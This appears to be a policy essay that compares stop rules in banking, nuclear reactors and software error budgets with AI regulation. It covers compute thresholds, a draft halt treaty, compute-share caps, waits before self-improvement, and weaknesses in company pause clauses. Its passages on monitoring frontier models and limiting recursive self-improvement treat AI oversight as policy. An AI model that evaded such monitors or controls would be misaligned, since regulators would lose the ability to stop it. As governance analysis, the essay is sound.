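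Regulators can be stricter than a bank's capital ratio alone would require. After a hearing, they can treat a bank in an unsafe condition as though it were one category lower, but they cannot use this power to place it in the critical category. This lets them act when a bank is badly run but its ratio still looks healthy.

Lawmakers can still change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. If a failed bank causes the insurance fund a "material loss", an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised it. Until 2010, a loss was material if it exceeded the greater of $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets. Congress then raised the figure to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, and it later fell to $150 million and then $50 million. The law now also allows a temporary increase to $75 million if an inspector general certifies that more than 30 such reviews are likely within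 a year and would hinder other oversight. Writing the exception in advance at least stops officials from inventing one during a crisis.

### Reactors

The licence of an American nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which set operating limits based on the plant's safety analysis. In an example from a training text by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specification sets that pressure as the limit.

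Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, an operator whose reactor exceeds a safety limit must shut it down, notify the NRC and review the cause. The operator may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it. Where automatic protection guards a safety limit, it must be set to act early enough to correct the problem before the reactor exceeds the limit.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that pressure can rise by 10 pounds a second, the protection takes five seconds to work and the gauge may read 25 pounds too low. The protection must then act at a reading of 1,250 pounds or below. This is the earlier trigger formula with subtraction in place of division, because the pressure rises by a steady amount instead of doubling. The protection acts automatically, so nobody in the control room has to weigh the cost of stopping.

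Other limits, called "limiting conditions for operation", set the lowest level of working equipment that a reactor needs to operate safely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 1980 that safety systems have backups so that a single failure cannot disable them, and that a plant that has lost a backup must therefore act within a specified time. The plant may still be safe, but another failure could leave it unprotected.

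The operator can usually keep the reactor running during repairs, up to a time limit called the completion time. For example, operators of one family of reactors had 72 hours to repair one of the duplicate sets of equipment in the containment spray system, which sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff later prepared a model licence amendment to extend this to seven days. Changes like this loosen a limit for many plants without anyone granting a waiver.

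When a failure isn't covered by a reactor's technical specifications, the default is to shut the reactor down. One plant's specifications, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, require hot shutdown within eight hours, with the chain reaction stopped but the coolant still hot, and cold shutdown within the next 30. A draft from the TSTF, an industry task force on technical specifications, has a similar sequence that ends after 37 hours.

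The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also decide not to enforce a shutdown. Its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) gives a safety reason: a reactor is safest when running steadily or fully shut down, and moving between the two can add risk. If a repair needs slightly more time than the specifications allow, ordering a shutdown might put the public in more danger than waiting.

To obtain a notice, the operator must demonstrate that the extra running time brings no net increase in risk once it has taken compensating steps, such as postponing other maintenance. One measure of the added risk is:

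added risk = (damage rate with the equipment out − normal damage rate) × extra time

The damage rate here is the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. Suppose it is normally 1 in 100,000 per year and a broken pump raises it to 5 in 100,000. Running for three more days would then add a risk of about 1 in 3 million. The compensating steps have to offset this added risk, and the NRC also considers the risk that shutting down the plant would pose.

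The manual's conditions are meant to keep such waivers rare. The NRC considers a request only if the operator could not reasonably have avoided the situation and a licence amendment cannot resolve it in time. Operators may not use a waiver for routine maintenance or plan on requesting one when something breaks. In earlier guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) acknowledged that the operator violates its licence during the extra time, and that the NRC must still consider enforcement action over what caused the situation.

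Commercial pressure can still influence the system. The NRC can grant an emergency licence amendment without prior public notice when failing to act in time would shut a plant down or keep it from restarting. The amendment must involve no significant hazard, and the NRC will refuse to skip public notice if the operator has abused the procedure. Good decisions therefore depend on the operator describing the risk honestly and the NRC being able to check that description.

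### Software

A software team that promises 99.9 percent availability accepts that its service may fail 0.1 percent of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days. This allowance is called an error budget, and Google's engineers popularised its use. Once the budget is used up, the team freezes new releases, usually except for security fixes and urgent repairs, and works on reliability.

Suppose a faulty release takes a service down for 30 minutes on day 3, leaving 13.2 minutes in the downtime budget. A 15-minute failure on day 12 exceeds the budget by 1.8 minutes, so releases freeze. If the team counts failures over the previous 30 days, the first failure drops out of the count on day 33. Only 15 minutes of downtime then count against the budget, so releases can resume after a three-week freeze without anyone having to argue for a restart.

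The budget also helps settle a common dispute between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and the people who keep the service running, who worry that every change may break something. Both groups can agree on a number before either knows who will be responsible for the next failure. Developers also have a reason to test carefully, because a bad release uses up budget they need for later releases.

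A team can also watch how quickly it is using up the budget. If it counts failed requests instead of minutes, a fault that affects 1 percent of requests will use up a 30-day budget in three days. An alarm on the failure rate can therefore alert the team well before the freeze, much as a fuel forecast lets a captain act before the tanks run low.

The rule's weakness is that the company chooses the target, measures the failures and decides whether to enforce the freeze. Lowering the target from 99.9 to 99.5 percent would raise the allowance from 43.2 to 216 minutes and end the freeze in the example immediately. Customers may notice the worse service and complain, but no regulator has to approve the change.

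The error budget also allows small failures in exchange for faster work. That makes sense when a failure makes a website briefly unavailable, because the team can usually reverse the release and learn from the mistake. It makes much less sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a single failure might exceed any reasonable budget.

### What AI could borrow

The table sets the four rules against the six elements.

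| Element | Fuel | Capital | Reactors | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Fuel expected on landing | Capital relative to assets | Readings such as pressure; working safety equipment | Minutes of failure in 30 days |
| Limit | 30 minutes' flight for a jet | Tangible equity of 2% of assets | Values from the safety analysis; minimum working equipment | 43.2 minutes at 99.9% availability |
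| Margin | Time between forecast and landing | Capital left when restrictions begin | Gap below the safety limit; backups still working during repairs | Unspent minutes |
| Trigger | Forecast below the final reserve | Fall into a lower category | Automatic setting reached; repair time exceeded | Budget spent, or an earlier alarm |
| Required action | Declare an emergency | Accept restrictions, then receivership | Shut down | Freeze releases |
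| Waiver and restart | No waiver in flight; refuel before flying again | Renewable delay with FDIC agreement; restrictions ease as capital recovers | Enforcement discretion; NRC authorises restart after a safety limit | Company decides; releases resume as failures drop out of the count |

AI lacks three things that make the fuel, capital and reactor rules workable. One is an agreed unit for measuring danger. Developers and regulators have no unit comparable to kilograms of fuel for measuring how close a model is to helping with a weapon.

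Fuel limits also depend on a known rate of consumption. Airlines plan fuel from the recorded consumption of each aircraft, and the basic European fuel scheme draws on large amounts of safety data from across the industry. The abilities that training will produce are hard to predict, so AI developers cannot yet copy the MAYDAY trigger nearly as confidently as a captain can use it.

AI also lacks an outside controller with enough knowledge and power to respond quickly. Air traffic controllers can clear a path for an aircraft, the FDIC can refuse to let a failing bank stay open, and the NRC can keep a reactor shut. A developer's declaration would be much less useful if the office that received it couldn't act on it. In this respect, voluntary AI policies are more like software error budgets, because the company that wants to continue also decides whether it may.

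Several features of these rules could be applied to AI without a new unit of measurement. A law could make permission to continue lapse after 90 days unless a regulator renewed it in writing and a second agency agreed. It could require a developer that crosses a limit to get outside authorisation before restarting. It could also let companies declare a possible problem early without penalty, so that they have less reason to wait until they are certain.

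The reactor rule for equipment may be the easiest to adapt. Suppose a developer must have two independent systems monitoring its most capable model. If one fails, the developer has 72 hours to repair it or suspend the model. If both fail, it must suspend the model immediately. An inspector could check this without measuring the model's abilities, but would confirm only that the monitors were running. Someone would still need evidence that they could catch dangerous behaviour. Reactor specifications are based on a safety analysis of how the equipment performs in an accident, and AI monitoring has no equally mature basis.

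The NRC's reason for allowing waivers applies only partly to AI. A developer can usually save a training run and pause it without creating a new physical hazard, so it would be hard to argue that stopping was more dangerous than continuing. But suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies depend on could cause harm. A waiver for a model in use might therefore be justified for long enough to move those customers to a safer system, even if the rule requires the developer to stop training its successor immediately.

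## What AI laws, proposals and company policies require

The AI laws in force in Europe and California impose duties on developers that reach a set level of training compute, but allow them to keep training. Rules that would make them stop are mostly still bills, draft treaties, or companies' own promises.

### Duties without a stop

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model belongs to the "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if it passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026. The Commission can also put a model in the class because of its capabilities alone, so using less compute does not guarantee that a developer avoids the duties.

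The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The second condition makes this a forecast trigger, like the one for an airliner's fuel, which matters because large training runs go quickly. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that several proposals use as a unit of computing power, performs 10^25 operations in about 15 days if the chips work at 40 percent of their rated speed. If notice were due only two weeks after the crossing, the developer could have used almost twice that much compute by then. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning stage, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, since developers allocate compute well before a large run and can work out in advance that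 it will cross the threshold.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as a failing American bank does, but a developer that loses the argument only has to take on the extra duties, whereas the bank has to close.

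The European Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes the definition of a developer as one that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a company comes under the law when it starts the training run, even if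 it never releases the model.

A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, which may be the most useful part of the law for anyone who wants binding limits. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, which also applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and banned false statements. Only the state's attorney general can sue. If a developer voluntarily promises in its framework to halt at some level and then carries on, the state can enforce that promise.

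The fine is small, however. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. In the earlier example of a halt that costs $2 billion, the attorney general would have to prove 2,000 violations before the fines matched the cost of obeying, so nearly all the deterrent effect has to come from damage to the company's reputation.

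The company also writes the document that the state enforces, so promising less lowers its legal risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document it can't be fined for breaking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

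New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law also rely mainly on disclosure.

### Stops tied to compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty with a lower ceiling than the Sanders bill and a much longer halt, possibly lasting decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The institute thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections.

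| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Later training of a finished or pre-treaty model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

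To start a run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute it would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. If monitoring then revealed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause until it judged the run safe. A country that discovered a run above the ceiling would have to report it and halt it.

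The limit on clusters makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At their full rated speed, they take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Anyone training past the limit in a reasonable time would need far more chips, housed in a building that inspectors can visit. Countries would have 120 days to gather and register their larger clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until somebody certified its destruction.

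Developers had already trained models with more compute than the ceiling allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using those models but bar anyone from training new ones with that much compute. The treaty's drafters call their numbers best guesses. They would rather limit abilities directly, but they chose compute because abilities are hard to predict before training.

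If a rule applies only after test results come in, the developer already has the dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the treaty, argues that this is too late. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a country trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, other countries could not confirm that no copy survived. Governments would then have to watch every cluster large enough to run it, which is much harder than watching the few large enough to train it.

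This argument for an early limit is strong if a model is dangerous as soon as it exists. It is weaker if the danger comes mainly from wide release, because a developer can then still prevent the harm by testing the model and keeping it secure.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new and more efficient methods, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of a dangerous model, and the release of an autonomous model. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and countries' refusal to accept inspection. The ratings are his own judgement, but they support an order of work in which a government that is not ready to halt anything first tracks chips and builds up its inspectorate, so that a later government can choose to halt.

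Algorithmic progress is the main threat to any fixed compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a model that once needed 9 × 10^24, well above the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. One year at the highest rate would have a larger effect than three years at the lowest.

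The treaty therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or training harder to monitor. Governments would check this partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Its drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make the task manageable. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the ban to stay narrow. The ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because research ideas can't be detected from electricity use.

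A second way to deal with progress is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", with an expert panel that revises the threshold as methods improve. It cites the AI Act as a precedent, because the Commission can change the Act's threshold without a full vote in the European Parliament. The panel would measure progress with broad tests of ability. If a score that used to require 10^25 FLOP now required 4 × 10^24, the panel would cut the threshold to 40 percent of its old value, and then somewhat further because the tests are imprecise. But the panel can react only to improvements that somebody has found and revealed, so the threshold would always lag behind the best secret method.

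Their proposal also tries to make stopping automatic, like the protection system in a reactor. Chips would have a built-in cap on operations, or would need a licence to keep running, so that a large unauthorised run would fail without anyone intervening. Registers of chips and their buyers would show where the hardware is, while export controls and production quotas would limit how much of it exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to the hardware.

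An agreement may also weaken with age even if nobody breaks it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries that join voluntarily, pay to monitor each other and can respond if the other cheats. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But the supply of compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frontier, which the pause holds fixed.

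As an invented example, suppose such a project would take 16 months at the start of a pause, and the compute available to it doubles every year. After one year it would take eight months, and after two years four. If the other country takes six months to discover the project and react, the pause is safe after the first year but not after the second.

In Gan's own example, cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These months depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast for a real treaty. The mechanism applies beyond this example, and it creates a difficulty for the draft by Scher and colleagues, who want a halt lasting decades but would let countries keep their chips and factories make more. They considered having countries decommission both,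 after which a cheat might need ten years or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version because it keeps existing AI services running, and they rely on strong inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules.

A country that stopped alone would have far less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan suggests that a lead could last longer than it appears, because the follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. If Gan is right, a leader might be able to pause for a while during negotiations without losing its lead, but a unilateral stop would still not be a substitute for an agreement.

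### Capping the share of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making its AI more capable. Such a budget would slow that work without stopping it. In the paper's illustration, this share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while the share serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51 percent. The company could keep earning money from its existing models, perhaps more than before, so it would lose less by complying than it would under a halt.

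The plan depends on the company logging the chip type, hours used and account responsible for every job. Depending on the job, the company would also record the model, the data or code, and any further jobs that the job started. Staff would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and estimate how much hardware sat idle.

Then the company would classify each job, using AI and people. Anything that makes models more capable counts towards the cap, including work that also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, the training itself, and any internal use of AI that supports these. In the illustration, 64 percent of compute goes directly to such research, and another 2 percent goes to customer work that the company later uses for training. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition has many borderline cases. They think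 the definition is good enough if nobody can make models much more capable through work outside the cap.

The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and an explanation of any discrepancies. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capped category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute reported as outside the cap belonged inside it, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent did, the chance would drop to 45 percent, and in either case someone would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

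Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company would have strong reasons to evade it. Executives might lie, staff might gradually start choosing convenient labels, or a group might hide work from its own managers. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure.

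If the error figure means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a developer that reported 20 percent could be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than the cap allows. To keep the true share below 20 percent, a regulator would have to set the trigger at a reported 14 percent. The error figure is an estimate based on argument, for a system that no company has yet run under a binding cap, so a cautious regulator might set the trigger even lower.

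A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also allows the absolute amount to grow. Cutting that share from 66 to 20 percent reduces capabilities work by a factor of 3.3, but if the company's compute doubled every year, the work would return to its old level in about 21 months. Lifland and colleagues suggest minimum shares that would leave no more than 5 percent for capabilities. At the same growth rate, undoing that cut would take almost four years. A permanent slowdown would need a cap that tightens as the company grows, or one on the absolute amount.

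Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first put the disclosure in their SB 53 frameworks, where a false report might bring a fine. Because that fine is so small, they want to move the disclosure as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then also check the figures more carefully, to avoid being caught signing a false statement.

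### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days restricts what a company may do with a new model rather than how it trains one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the company, and pacing the frontier.

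A wait limits how fast a chain of self-improvement can run. If every model must wait 90 days before it helps to build its successor, the chain can have only about four steps a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six steps, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted allows 26. The nine months suggested by Lifland and colleagues would allow little more than one. A wait guards better against a rapid series of improvements than against one sudden jump, because it does not limit the size of each step.

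Such a rule is easier to check than a capability, because an inspector mainly needs two dates. The compute logs in Dean and Larsen's plan could help supply those dates, because they would show which model ran, when, and what research jobs it launched. The law would still have to define a new model. Otherwise, a company that trained one system continuously could claim that it had never finished a successor, or that each week's version was only an update.

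Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. Thresholds don't restrict harmless large models, and they can cover a dangerous small one. Unlike a compute cap, they also let a company earn permission to continue by improving its safeguards. Their main drawback is that the regulator must wait until there is something to test. Someone who accepts Barnett's argument that a finished model may be impossible to contain will want a compute limit as well, even if compute is a poor guide to danger.

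Amodei also rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would consider a pause desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei's concern is that China would not pause, verification might address it, but inspections would not persuade him if he opposes even a universal pause.

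### What companies have promised

The companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science.

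One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy of pausing development when its safeguards fell short. The highest score was 50 percent, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each received. Most of the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. The four leaders' clauses had quite different weaknesses.

OpenAI promised to halt development at its critical thresholds but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but its language about deployment was weaker, and it mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the clause might not apply if a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability. xAI set its tolerance for misuse in numbers, at more than 100 deaths or over $1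 billion in damage from certain attacks, but wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down the system concerned.

OpenAI and Anthropic had comparative clauses too. Anthropic wrote that if another developer had already created similar dangers without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk, so it might relax its own requirements. This is partly reasonable, because a halt by the second company does not undo the harm done by the first. However, such a rule fully binds only the first company to reach the danger, and that company has the most commercial reason to argue that it has not reached it.

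Most triggers were vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical risk thresholds, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. OpenAI's trigger for AI that improves itself was more exact. It required progress equal to a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That could be measured, but waiting months to confirm it uses up time needed to respond. If a generation once took five months and now takes one, three more generations would pass during a three-month wait.

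Seven of the twelve also scored 10 percent or less on how often they would test. Without a fixed interval, nobody can calculate how far below the limit the trigger has to be. Anthropic received full marks because it specified both a time period and an amount of compute growth.

It was often unclear who could order a stop. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A clause that depends on the company's judgement is even weaker if nobody there is responsible for challenging the people who want to continue.

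The overall percentages call for some caution, because SaferAI measured the companies against an ideal that its own researchers had helped to develop, and scoring a sentence as 25 or 50 percent involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that a written promise may not reflect what a company does. Companies also revise these texts. The evidence about the stop clauses is firmer, because anyone can see that "may" does not require a stop.

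### Objections to giving someone the power to stop

Companies defend flexible wording by saying that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to specify every response. This is a fair reason to revise a threshold, but a weaker reason to leave open what happens when a model reaches it. A company can admit that its threshold is provisional and still commit to pausing when a test reaches it, naming the person who decides and the evidence needed to restart. The AI Act instead sets an exact number that applies by default and lets a developer show that its model is an exception.

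Another danger is regulatory capture, because the companies that know most about AI will help to write the rules and may steer them towards things they already do. SB 53 changed in ways that suited developers before it passed. Besides the lower fine, the California State Assembly analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements and a narrower set of reportable incidents, mainly those that had caused harm. These changes may reflect lobbying or ordinary compromise, but they reduced what a regulator could learn before an accident.

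Responding to Amodei's plan, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would choose the auditors and decide what counts as good enough. He doubts anyone could write a reporting requirement that a determined company would find hard to game. Embedded evaluators might help, since they could see more than the company chooses to publish, but he says developers have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

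Amodei responds to the fear of weak federal rules by proposing that they serve as a minimum. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei says that states should mostly remain free to go further, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company would then gain less from capturing one regulator, because it would still face other states and the courts. The drawback is that rules would differ between states. Liability also cannot replace a limit that has to work in advance, because courts usually act after the harm.

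The opposite fear is that the regulator would be too powerful for anyone to control. The draft treaty gives ample grounds for this fear, since it would require computing equipment to be registered and let officials interview researchers and inspect training data. The head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development could be worse, leaving the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That reply will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will see a definite loss of privacy and freedom, accepted to guard against a speculative danger.

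Some of the draft's checks do not depend on this forecast. An emergency change to a threshold lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the council. This protects developers from an overreaching official, but it also lets either country block a permanent reduction. If algorithms keep improving despite the ban on research, the ceiling has to fall to give the same protection, and a deadlock would leave it at its old level. Under American banking law, by contrast, a deadlock between the agencies closes the bank.

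## Whether the measured quantity tracks the danger

A limit on training compute protects people only if the models trained with the most compute are also the most dangerous. Two papers from 2024 disagreed about how far this was true, and later changes in how developers build models made the question harder to answer.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as a first filter because more compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), which tends to increase its capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. They admitted that each of these relationships is imprecise. Capabilities can jump while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

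They saw practical advantages in using compute. A developer can estimate it before training, and a company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies. They estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They compared the filter to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

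In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the link between compute and capability was already breaking down. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Such comparisons overstate the gap in compute, because a developer can train a small model on more data. Her other objections are harder to answer, namely that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number, and that the rules did not specify clearly enough which operations to count.

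Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. But neither side would have let compute alone decide whether work must stop, though the Sanders bill and the draft treaty would. Heim and Koessler wanted crude measures to trigger only requirements that burden companies little and can be reversed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about registration, where a badly placed threshold makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A badly placed stop can cost billions of dollars or miss the dangerous model.

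### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

The standard estimate of how quickly better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

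*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the compute needed to match an ability somebody has already reached falls much faster. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, it tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach that score. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

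The table shows how much compute an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would need after two years at each of these rates. The last column gives the time needed on 16 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed. That is the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 50 years |
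| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 5 days |

At threefold a year, the threshold is badly out of date after two years, but inspectors can still find the computers. At 16-fold, somebody could train the model on an unregistered cluster in one summer. At 60-fold, the run would be too small for the treaty to require anyone to report it.

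The higher rates rest on thin evidence. Some scores had only two or three models to fit a trend to, and the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The analysis gives an expected rate of 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. One critic objected in the comments that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, so newer models may look better than they are. The critic still thought threefold was too low for catching up, and predicted roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year for one level of performance.

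The slower and faster estimates also measure different things. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. If a ceiling prevents anyone from building the first dangerous model, imitators have no such model to distil. The ceiling may therefore go out of date at roughly the slower rates until somebody breaks it, and at the faster rates afterwards.

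A ceiling on compute might slow the efficiency gains that weaken it over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, much of the measured progress came from larger runs, and capping their size would hold some of it back. This result depends on extrapolating from experiments to much larger runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better training data may instead account for most of the gains. A ban on research into algorithms would then leave a large source of those gains untouched. Epoch also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

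A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as developers' budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A regulator could be inspecting dozens of ordinary models while a dangerous one stays below the threshold because it was trained more efficiently.

### Compute that the threshold misses

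Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because finetuning usually took about 1 percent as much. But they reported that improvements made after pretraining could raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. The AI Act's recitals also count the compute used for finetuning and for producing artificial training data.

Counting the later stages of training does little to solve the problem when those stages use little compute. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP, that share would raise the total only to about 1.04 × 10^25. A large gain in ability can therefore come with very little increase in the compute counted.

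Training compute does not always track ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 was clearly more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI found that it probably used less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. That gap is about as large as a year of progress at the frontier and, by the paper's conversion, corresponds to handling tasks about eight times as long.

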